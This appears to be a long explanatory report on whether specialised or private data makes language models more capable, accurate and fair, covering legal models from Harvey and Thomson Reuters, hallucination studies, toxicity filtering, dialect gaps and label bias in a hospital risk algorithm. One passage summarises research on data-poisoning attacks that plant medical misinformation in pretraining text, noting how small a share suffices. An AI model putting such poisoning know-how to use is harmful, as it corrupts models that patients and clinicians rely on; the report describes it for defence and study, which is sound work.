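Harvey returned to training in August 2026 with Tenet, a model built on the open-weight general model Kimi K3. This time it used reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, rather than teaching the model more law by having it read cases. Each assignment had a short request written as if by a law firm partner, a file of more and less relevant documents, and a rubric with about 50 criteria on average. The model searched the file and drafted the work, which another language model scored. Harvey drew on synthetic, public and expert-written data, and says it used no customer data.

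On assignments that Harvey had kept out of training, Tenet met every criterion almost twice as often as Kimi K3, an increase of nine percentage points. On contract work, the increase was two points. But the training added little legal knowledge. On the hard questions in a test of professional reasoning, the score rose from 36.0 to 36.8 percent, a difference that Harvey says was not statistically significant. Kimi K3 apparently had most of the necessary knowledge already, but needed training in applying it to long assignments.

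Harvey also reports that Tenet beat Kimi K3 on other companies' benchmarks, but part of the difference comes from the software around the model. On one test of corporate legal work, running Kimi K3 in Harvey's software without further training raised its score from the published 58.8 percent to 67.5 percent. Harvey's main comparison uses the lower score.

A related experiment involved due diligence, in which lawyers search a company's documents for risks before a merger. A task could include up to 80 million tokens of documents, far more than a model can read at once, so Harvey set up GLM-5.2 to divide the reading among several assistant models. This system met 46.1 percent of the criteria. After training on records of its own most thorough attempts, with no new text about law, it met 60.1 percent. It had mainly learned to delegate more of the reading.

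In 2024 Harvey added specialised text because its general model lacked legal knowledge. By 2026 a stronger general model had much less to learn from that kind of text, but a good deal to learn from practice. Harvey still uses general models, and OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how Harvey uses GPT-6 Astra to analyse information and draft documents.

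### A profession's text and a firm's files

Thomson's documents and the cases Harvey added in 2024 are mostly profession-wide data, because any lawyer in the same field might need them. Some of this text is private, such as editors' notes on cases, but much of what it explains is public law that was probably already in a general model's training data.

Firm-level data is specific to one organisation. For a law firm, it includes the terms negotiated for a client, the clauses its partners prefer and the reasons an old dispute settled. Bridgewater's labels were also firm-level data.

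Harvey tested this kind of knowledge with about 100 million tokens of invented client files, in which a model had to find useful precedents. An ordinary model searched the files again for every question. Harvey and a partner company, Engram, instead had a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, process the files in advance. It condensed them into a million tokens of notes and then trained on questions and answers it had generated from them.

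Study raised the share of criteria the small model met by more than 15 percent and cut the number of tokens it used by 58 percent. The small model became competitive with leading general models at about a tenth of their cost per question. In this test, private text let a small model do work that would otherwise need a large one, but it did not give the small model a clear lead over a large one that could search the same files.

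Real client files would be harder than invented ones because they contain drafts, contradictions and agreements that later ones replaced. They are also confidential. A search tool can check whether a lawyer is allowed to see a document before opening it, but once a model has learned the document in training, nobody can reliably hide its contents from one user and show them to another.

As with a hospital's records, search is enough when one document holds the answer, but training is more useful for patterns spread over many documents. A lawyer can search the firm's files for the liability limit a client accepted in a 2019 contract. A model trained on thousands of the firm's negotiations could learn how much the firm usually concedes on such limits when its client is the smaller party.

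The amount of specialised text also affects how often it should be repeated. In the music experiments, repeating 300 million tokens dozens of times helped, while 30 million tokens worked better with a few repetitions late in training. An archive of 100 million tokens falls between the two, so a firm with that much text should probably start with few repetitions, plenty of general text and a merge to limit the damage.

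Before doing any of this, the firm could give the newest general model a search tool and test it on a few hundred real questions. If the model fails because it found the wrong document, the firm needs better search. If it found the right documents but handled them badly, the firm needs something closer to Harvey's practice assignments. Training on the private text itself is most likely to help with the remaining questions, which depend on patterns across the firm's own work.

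## Whether specialised data makes answers more accurate

The lawyers who compared Thomson with its rivals rated its legal answers as more complete but about equally sound, so a model can become more useful in a field without making fewer mistakes in it. Whether specialised data reduces mistakes depends on what causes them.

### Three sources of error

Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether a 2015 ruling is still good law, and the model answers yes, although a higher court overruled it in 2022. The model may never have learned of the later decision because its training text barely mentioned it. It may have guessed when it should have answered that it was unsure. Or it may have correctly learned data that was wrong, for example because the developer included a 2019 textbook without checking it against later cases.

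Specialised data can supply missing facts, and experts can correct wrong ones. Guessing is harder to fix with data, because it depends on whether training rewards a model for admitting ignorance. SimpleQA Verified, one of the tests that Chen and colleagues ran on Thomson, has 1,000 short factual questions and marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. If a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions, guesses the other 50 and gets five of them right, both shares are 55 percent and it scores 55. A model with the same knowledge that declines the other 50 questions has shares of 50 and 100 percent, and scores about 67, which is 12 points higher.

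Better data can't remove false statements entirely. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical work by Kalai and Vempala showing that a calibrated language model must produce some false statements, or hallucinations, however good its training data is. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. A developer can still reduce the number of hallucinations that reach users by training the model to decline to answer or by giving it documents to consult.

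### Teaching a model new facts

Researchers had long suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know would teach it to invent others, because it would be practising confident answers it had no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on a mid-sized model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They asked it each factual question, such as who founded an organisation, many times with different prompts, and counted the fact as unknown if it never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on questions outside the training data.

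The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than facts it already had some grasp of. Its accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. As it went on to learn the rest, it gave more false answers to other questions. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

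K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the dataset. If half of the dataset is unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6 percent when the model has learned only the known half. The prediction falls to 36.4 percent once the model has learned the unknown half too.

The damage extended to facts the model had known well. The researchers trained one copy only on unknown facts, then tested it on questions the original model had always answered correctly. It got 95.6 percent right at the best stopping point, but 55.8 percent after 50 passes.

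Stopping early or removing the unknown examples prevented most of this harm. But both remedies work by keeping the model from learning the new facts, and those facts may be what a company wanted to teach it. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining. That fits Harvey's experience with Tenet, which improved at legal assignments while gaining little legal knowledge. The best examples for this purpose were facts that the model got right only some of the time. Training on those gave an overall accuracy of 43.6 percent, compared with 40.5 percent when training on facts it already knew firmly.

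Later work confirms the danger but gives a different account of when it is greatest. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people and gave each one a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They trained a small Qwen model on facts about some of these people through continued pretraining and held back the rest. When they then fine-tuned it on one kind of fact, such as universities, using only the held-back people, its accuracy on that kind of fact for the people from the earlier training fell by more than half. This took three passes through the data, a normal amount of fine-tuning, so the damage doesn't require the extreme 50 passes of the earlier study. They repeated their key experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

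The overall share of new facts mattered less than whether any one kind of fact was entirely new. If the training data included some universities that the model already knew, accuracy fell gradually as the number of new ones grew. If all the universities were new, even a few of them severely reduced accuracy.

Dang and colleagues traced this to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word of the input influences the next. After the model was trained on new facts, the person's name had less influence on its answer and the surrounding words had more. In effect, the model had learned to answer a question about someone's university with a plausible university, whoever the person was. The errors also spread to other questions with similar wording. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the name's influence and made false answers much rarer.

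Private data is likely to contain kinds of fact that are wholly new to a model, such as the sums a firm's clients paid in confidential settlements. These results suggest mixing those sums with figures from public settlements that the model can already recall. However, neither study tested real professional data, and both used short questions with a single answer. Thomson's developers taught new material mostly through long documents and rewritten versions of them, so the findings apply less directly to that training.

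### Looking facts up

Retrieval avoids the problem of teaching a model facts by letting it read the relevant document when it answers. Legal publishers have made strong claims for it. Magesh and colleagues quote LexisNexis promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" and Casetext, a legal AI company, saying that its assistant "does not make up facts".

To check such claims, Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal questions and set their analysis plan in advance. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and GPT-4, then reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. An answer that cited a real source for a claim the source didn't support therefore counted as a hallucination, although a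 publisher could still describe the citation as genuine.

The legal products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but still did so on 17 to 33 percent of questions. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65 percent of its answers correct. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42 percent of questions and hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI or Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of questions, either refusing to answer or failing to provide proper citations.

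Leaving out incomplete answers raises the hallucination rate to about 21 percent for Lexis+ AI, about 44 percent for Westlaw and more than 40 percent for Practical Law. Practical Law's tool matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate across all answers mostly because it completed so few. An incomplete answer is safer than a guess, but it leaves the lawyer with most of the research still to do.

In a trial question before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The database presumably contained the 2022 decision, but the system still got the answer wrong. Search tools usually rank documents by how closely their text matches the question, and an overruled case or a rule from another state can match as well as the law that applies. Magesh and colleagues add that a model's training data may cover a general rule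 far more than its exceptions, and the model may follow the general rule even when the retrieved document states an exception. In such cases, specialised training could make retrieval more accurate by teaching the model how to weigh the documents it finds.

These products date from early 2024, and both the models and the search tools have since changed. A later test by the benchmarking company Vals AI found a much smaller gap between legal and general products. According to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, three legal research tools and ChatGPT scored within four points of one another and above a group of lawyers. The legal tools did slightly better than ChatGPT overall. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, so the result doesn't show how much the products in the earlier study have improved.

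### What training did to Thomson's accuracy

Chen and colleagues published factuality scores for two sizes of Thomson and for the Qwen models from which Thomson was built. The tests cover short factual questions and faithfulness to supplied documents, including whether a model detects contradictions between two documents. The large Thomson model scored 73.7, down from 76.2 for the Qwen model it was built from, while the small one scored 61.1, up from 58.8.

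An intermediate model's results help to explain why scores moved in opposite directions for the two model sizes. Before adding professional text, the developers adjusted how the models answer politically contested questions, and they published the result as Snowdon.

| Measure (out of 100) | Large Qwen | Large Snowdon | Large Thomson | Small Qwen | Small Snowdon | Small Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
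| General factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 54.1 | 49.9 | 54.4 | 21.2 | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| Legal research: claims supported by cited sources | 85 | 71 | 83 | 84 | 79 | 87 |
| Legal research: completeness | 82 | 71 | 87 | 71 | 69 | 81 |
| Tax research: claims supported by cited sources | 83 | 67 | 80 | 68 | 73 | 89 |

If Snowdon is a fair stand-in for the model that entered the later stages, those stages raised general factuality by about two points at both sizes, and the large model's loss came from the earlier adjustment. Professional text was only one part of the later stages, so the gain, like Thomson's legal scores, may not be due to that text alone.

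On short factual questions, neither model scored much higher than the Qwen model it started from. The large Qwen model scored more than twice as high as the small one before any specialised training, so the choice of starting model mattered far more for recalling general facts than anything Thomson Reuters added. Because these tests contain little law, they would not show whether Thomson had learned more legal facts.

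### Rewarding a model for its citations

Thomson's developers also tried to reduce unsupported claims by rewarding good citations in reinforcement learning. A program checks that each cited authority exists in a database, that the written citation and its link lead to the same document, and that the format is correct. It also discourages the model from citing one source over and over. If a report cites u different sources, and source i appears nᵢ times, the score for variety is:

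D = u / Σ √nᵢ

A report that cites a single case four times gets 1/√4, or 0.5.

Another language model then breaks the report into claims and compares each with the sources cited in the same paragraph. A claim scores 1 if a source fully supports it and 0.5 if a source partly does. An uncited claim scores 0.1, though it can score 1 if it follows from claims the model has already verified. A claim with an irrelevant citation scores 0.05, and a claim that its source contradicts scores 0.

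During the first stage of reinforcement learning, the share of the small model's claims that were fully supported by their sources rose from about 47 to 65 percent. Uncited claims fell from 13 percent to about 1 percent, and claims with irrelevant citations fell from 19 to 14 percent. The model learned to cite more often and more relevantly, but its sources still contradicted nearly the same share of its claims. Better citations still help lawyers, who can check a claim much faster with the right document attached.

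The finished small Thomson model supported its claims better than the small Qwen model in law, tax and journalism. The large Thomson model supported its claims slightly less well than the large Qwen model in all three fields, although its legal and tax reports were more complete. The small and large Thomson models may have differed because only the small one seems to have received citation rewards in the final stage of training.

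The reward also measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a claim that rests on an overruled case can score full marks if the case contains it. Chen and colleagues used a separate reward to train the model to identify the paragraphs of a decision that a later court had overruled.

### Company content and the open web

In the legal research test, every model had the same tools for searching company content, so differences in score reflect the models rather than the material they could search. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Thomson on supported claims (86 against 83) and completeness (89 against 87). A general model with access to Westlaw could apparently do this work at least as well as one also trained on Westlaw's contents.

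Thomson Reuters advertises a different comparison. According to Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, Thomson with company content beat leading general models with web access on both completeness and support for claims. The company's own experts wrote the 53 test questions. Thomson could search Westlaw and Practical Law, while its rivals used the Brave search engine, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026). As in the lawyers' blind comparison, the systems differed in both model and content. Much of Thomson's advantage probably came from the content, since Opus did slightly better than Thomson when both had it.

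On Vals AI's Legal Research Bench, where models can search the web and a free database of cases, Thomson scored 73.4 with one attempt and 78.6 when it combined several drafts. The questions and marking differ from those of the company's own test, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much worse Thomson performs without Westlaw.

### Recognising a question it can't answer

Some questions have no correct answer until the person asking supplies more facts. In one of Thomson Reuters' test cases, a goat has injured two farmhands, but the question omits which state's law applies and who owns the goat. The model should ask for both facts or explain how the answer depends on them. Another test is a request to draft an argument based on a case that a court has overruled. The model should decline or explain why the case can't be used.

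Chen and colleagues combine these tests into a robustness score. The large model's score fell from 66.7 for Qwen to 60.3 for Thomson, while the small model's rose from 48.7 to 56.3. Claude Opus 4.8, a general model, scored 78.2. Training on a large library of law evidently didn't give Thomson an advantage in recognising when it lacked the basis for an answer. Again, most of the large model's loss appeared in Snowdon, which scored 42.2, so the professional stages seem to have recovered part of it.

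The combined score doesn't show how much of each change came from missing facts and how much from overruled cases. But it supports the view that developers have to train models directly for restraint, using questions the model should decline or ask for more information about.

### When the training data is wrong

Extra data lowers accuracy if its answers are wrong. When a reference answer is wrong, reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving that answer and penalises it for giving the right one.

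Such errors explain why, when Zhu and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen model, the one trained on expert-corrected database queries beat the one trained on the originals. They also trained a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, on the corrected data, and it reached 88.6 percent accuracy. They report that frontier models score in the mid-80s on this kind of work.

Changing the reward then raised the model's accuracy to 91.4 percent, removing about a quarter of the remaining errors. The new reward penalised queries that gave the right result only by luck. It also addressed a failure that affects legal retrieval too, in which a model ignores information it has been given. For example, one question defined "sodium-free" as containing zero sodium, but the model used its own threshold of less than five. This kind of mistake caused 24.2 percent of failures in a pilot analysis. To prevent it, the new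 reward required the model to restate each supplied definition as a condition and check its finished query against those conditions. Adding a vote among 16 attempts raised accuracy to 92.97 percent, about the same as the human score of 92.96.

The test dataset had errors in 52.8 percent of its examples, so Zhu and colleagues corrected it too. Otherwise, a model's correct answers could have been scored as wrong. Similarly, a company that tests models against its own unchecked records might reject a more accurate model because its answers don't match the errors in those records.

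False text can also do damage in pretraining, even as a tiny share of the data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack by planting medical misinformation in a training dataset. A 2025 summary of the same title on PSNet, a US government patient safety site, reports that even a small amount of false text resulted in harmful models. AMPLYFI's *Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the amount as 0.001 percent of the training data. In a collection as large as Thomson's, which has 200 billion tokens, that would be two million tokens, or about 130 long court opinions.

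The researchers used The Pile, an open collection in which most mentions of medical concepts come from the research database PubMed, according to the study's supplement. This large amount of good specialist text didn't protect the models from a little bad text. The attack was deliberate and aimed at chosen subjects, so scattered accidental errors might do less harm, but the result shows that a developer can't rely on the average quality of a dataset. Legal liability for company filings is a reason to expect fewer false statements in them, but it doesn't prevent errors introduced later, for instance when a language model rewrites the filings for training.

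Alber and colleagues also used specialised data to check a model's answers after it had written them. Their method compares the answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Thomson's citation check similarly compares each citation with a database of real documents. In both cases the model doesn't have to memorise the specialised data, and people can correct or update the data without retraining the model.

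### Matching the remedy to the error

For the lawyer asking about the 2015 ruling, the best way to supply the missing 2022 decision is to retrieve it from a current database. Retrieval makes false answers less common, but the legal products tested in 2024 still gave false answers to at least one question in six. Fine-tuning is the riskiest way to add new facts, especially facts of a kind the model knows nothing about. It works better for teaching a model to use facts it has learned or can look up.

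Models guess less when training rewards them for supporting their claims and admitting what they don't know. Thomson's results suggest that specialised text alone does little to encourage either. Models also make fewer errors when experts correct mistakes in their training data. The evidence for this is the strongest, because Zhu and colleagues trained the same model on the original and corrected versions of a dataset.

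## Whether specialised data reduces bias

A model can be accurate on average and still treat some groups of people worse than others. People call at least three such problems "bias", and each starts in a different part of the data. For example, a language model that sorts patients' messages for a hospital might write insults about an ethnic group because its training text contained them. It might misread messages in a dialect that was rare in its training text. It might also put sicker patients behind healthier ones because its developer trained it to predict something other than sickness.

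Training on company filings made two small models less likely to produce toxic text, but this addresses only hostile language. It doesn't help groups missing from the data, since few SEC filings are written in dialect, and it can't correct a label that measures the wrong thing.

### Hostile language about groups

Developers usually try to prevent hostile output by removing toxic text before pretraining. Shayne Longpre and colleagues measured the effect in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). When they removed the most toxic 9 percent of The Pile, a large open collection of text, the model's scores for toxic output fell by about 18 percent on average, and its ability to recognise toxic text fell by about 1 percent.

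Training a finished model further on clean text is less thorough. According to *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), this made models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but they still produced it in response to some prompts, possibly because they had memorised toxic passages. Wang and Levy used this kind of training with filings.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, questioned whether developers should remove toxic text at all. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. Every copy received the same clean web text from C4, about 20 billion tokens. The researchers then added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, ranging from 0 to 25 percent of the total. Because the clean text stayed the same, no copy could do worse merely from having less of it.

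They then tried to make each copy less toxic, mainly by steering. Steering shifts some of the model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token) away from the direction associated with toxicity as the model writes, without changing its parameters. The researchers used the Perspective classifier to score the toxicity of responses to prompts from two test sets on a scale of 0 to 100. They also measured the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model.

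| Training text | Steering | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
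| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean model was with strong steering, and it suffered far less damage. Its advantage was much smaller on the other test set, where it needed medium steering to come close to the clean model's best score and the damage was nearly the same. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10 percent made the steered models worse again.

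Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for human anatomy. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along the anatomy direction, so it starts to make mistakes about bodies. With an overlap of 0.3, the same push moves it only 3 units along the anatomy direction. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with other concepts, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of it. In the Olmo models, simple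 classifiers also detected toxicity from the activations more accurately when the training text included 4chan.

The benefit extended beyond steering to preference training, after which the model trained with 10 percent toxic text scored 27.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 38.9 for the clean one. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two models' scores were close, at 37.6 and 39.3.

If this explanation is right, a model trained only on filings or medical journals might have a poor concept of toxicity, and its developer would find it harder to correct any remaining toxicity. But the experiment used very small models and an extreme forum, and other work suggests that cleaning the data can be enough to reduce toxicity. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewrites toxic passages in the training text and keeps the rest of their meaning. The method lowered the probability of toxic output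 from GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, from 0.42 to 0.18.

A model does not always need to have seen something to learn how to handle it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found they could still align the resulting models on medical subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile such findings with those of Li and colleagues. Precise scientific facts come from a few documents, so a filter can keep them out of a model. Toxicity is not that kind of knowledge, and filtering seems to give less lasting protection against it.

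A developer who controls the later training might therefore keep some toxic text. But a developer who releases a model without later training has good reason to remove such text, because the 4chan model was the worst of all the models until it was corrected.

### Groups missing from the data

Filters that remove hostile text about a group often remove text by that group as well. Jesse Dodge and colleagues found this in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of C4, whose makers had deleted every web page containing any word on a list of sexual terms, slurs and obscenities. Dodge and colleagues used a program to estimate which variety of English each page was in. They found that the list had removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2 percent of those in English associated with White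 speakers.

In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31 percent fell into groups of documents that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. A word list can't distinguish a slur used as an insult from the same word reclaimed by the people it targets, or an obscene page from one about sexual health.

More recent collections have the same gap. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections for African American Language, their name for the variety. It made up as little as 0.007 percent of documents in the ordinary collections and 0.0009 percent, or about one in 110,000, in FineWeb-Edu, a baseline that keeps only highly educational pages. Most of the 16 automatic filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American Language.

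Even these counts are probably too high. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts that the classifier had identified, and fewer than half had recognisable features of the variety. Many were lists of search terms or rappers' names. More than a quarter of the texts from C4 might also be inappropriate for a model to imitate, though the speakers agreed very little about which texts were inappropriate or reinforced stereotypes. Adding every text the classifier identifies is therefore a poor way to fill the gap.

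Filters also differ in which groups they affect most. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web pages that mentioned identifiable people. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. A filter that kept pages resembling those popular on Reddit removed 33.1 percent and 44.6 percent respectively. A developer who checked only the word list would conclude that filtering reduces women's share of mentions, but the second filter has a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

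In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 word list had flagged 76.8 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 61.4 percent for women and 47.3 percent for men. Human annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the text the filters flagged. There were only two annotators, and the 88.5 percent isn't the filters' overall error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

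These studies show whose writing is missing from the data, but none of them trained a model on the missing text, so they don't measure how much worse a model serves those people. They still give a reason to doubt that specialised data will reduce bias. A collection of filings, court opinions or journal articles acts as a very strict filter, because it includes only people who write in a professional role and in formal English. FineWeb-Edu, the collection closest to that standard, contained the least African American Language.

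Specialised data can reduce bias if it comes from the people who are missing from other training data. A hospital's patient messages, for example, would contain the dialects its patients use, which would be rare in medical journals or a filtered web collection. The hospital would still have to check that it wasn't discarding those messages as low-quality text.

### A label that measured cost instead of illness

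Training data that includes every group and contains no hostile words can still produce a biased model if the label is wrong. Suppose a hospital has four candidates for two places in a programme that gives extra care to very sick patients. Because access to care is unequal, the hospital spends $2,000 a year per illness on its White patients and $1,300 on its Black patients.

| Patient | Race | Chronic illnesses | Yearly cost |
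|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | 5 | $10,000 |
| B | White | 4 | $8,000 |
| C | Black | 6 | $7,800 |
| D | Black | 3 | $3,900 |

If a model predicts cost perfectly, the places go to A and B, but if it predicts the number of illnesses, they go to C and A. Under the cost model, patient C, the sickest of the four, loses a place to B, who has two fewer illnesses, even though the model made no mistake in predicting cost.

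Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial program that used insurance claims to give each patient a risk score. The program was not a language model. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. At the large hospital the researchers studied, patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Doctors considered other patients for the programme if they scored above the 55th percentile.

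The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that gave automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. To estimate the effect of this disparity, the researchers simulated a fairer programme, replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

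The program was biased even though its developer had left race out of the inputs. It was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year, and hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible causes such as problems with transport and work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The program predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have found little wrong.

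To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and inputs:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
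| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The fairer model was also more accurate on the measure that mattered for care, because it found more of the illness. It did worse only at finding expensive patients.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. The patients who entered the programme were 19.2 percent Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have made the figure 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9 percent.

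The company that made the program then repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers replaced the cost label with one that combined predicted health and cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. The cost label, which came from private data, had therefore caused the bias, and other private data about the same kind of patients removed most of it.

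### Why more data can make a wrong label worse

A company that suspects its model is biased might try to correct the bias by adding more information about each person. If the label is a proxy for what the company wants to predict, this can make the bias worse.

In the example of the four patients, suppose the model is given only the number of illnesses each has. A straight line fitted to the table predicts about $1,370 more for each extra illness, so the model still ranks C first and A second. If the model is also given each patient's past spending, it predicts cost much better, but it gives C's place to B because C's care has been cheap.

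Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens. In a simple case, a developer should leave out a piece of information if, given the model's other inputs, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the real outcome, or the reverse. For example, if two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a heavily policed area, that person is more likely to be arrested again. But fewer offences lead to the same number of arrests there, so that person may be less likely to commit another crime. Adding the neighbourhood to the model then improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

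They tested the idea on an artificial version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model predicted cost from 150 pieces of information, and another predicted it from only the 128 about current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. However many patients the programme took, the second model found more of those who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

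If a label differs from the truth only by random error, more information generally helps. It does harm when the error follows a pattern, such as when the label is spending and hospitals spend less on one group. This matters for proprietary data because organisations hold more data on past spending, arrests and clicks than on anything else.

### Medical and legal models against general ones

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of specialised language models. The researchers gave models the records of 352 visits by children to an emergency department and asked them to rate each child's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They then added one phrase to the record, such as the child's race, a need for an interpreter or a lack of insurance, and asked again. The rating should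 not have changed, because the symptoms were the same and the researchers had told the models to ignore such details.

The study began with ten models and dropped one medical model because it gave different ratings when asked the same question again. The table shows how often the others kept their rating.

| Model | Kind | Unchanged after race or language added | Unchanged after insurance, income, neighbourhood or housing added | Changed by more than one level after race or language added |
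|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Trained for triage | 95.4% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | Medical | 89.5% | 93.3% | 1.6% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | Medical | 87.4% | 79.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 80.8% | 83.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | General | 77.2% | 74.2% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | Medical | 59.5% | 59.0% | 29.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 47.2% | 43.2% | 19.7% |
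| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 42.3% | 41.4% | 31.2% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | Medical | 28.3% | 29.3% | 54.9% |

Medical models appear both near the top of the table and at the bottom, so medical training did not reliably make a model less sensitive to these details. The largest models were among the worst. But the researchers did not test the general models that the medical ones were built from, so the table can't show whether medical text made any of them better or worse.

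The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B allow a fairer comparison because they differ only in fine-tuning. Aljohani and colleagues trained one on 245 handbook-style cases and about 117,000 written by a language model, each with an urgency rating. Nurses supplied the ratings for the larger set. Across all the phrases the researchers added to records, 16.02 percent of the original model's ratings changed, compared with 5.27 percent of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model still responded when the added phrase said that the child was having a seizure, choosing a more urgent rating in every case, while the original did so in 86 percent.

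Much of this improvement came from the model reacting less to any added phrase, rather than from treating groups more equally. The original model changed its rating in 15.9 percent of cases when the added phrase described the child as White and 19.0 percent when it described the child as Black. After fine-tuning, the figures were 4.8 and 4.3 percent. The gap between the groups narrowed, but it had been small compared with how often the model reacted to any added phrase. Fine-tuning also made one reaction worse. The model chose a less urgent rating in 10.5 percent of cases, up from 7.1 percent, when the added phrase described the child as arriving during a busy night or weekend.

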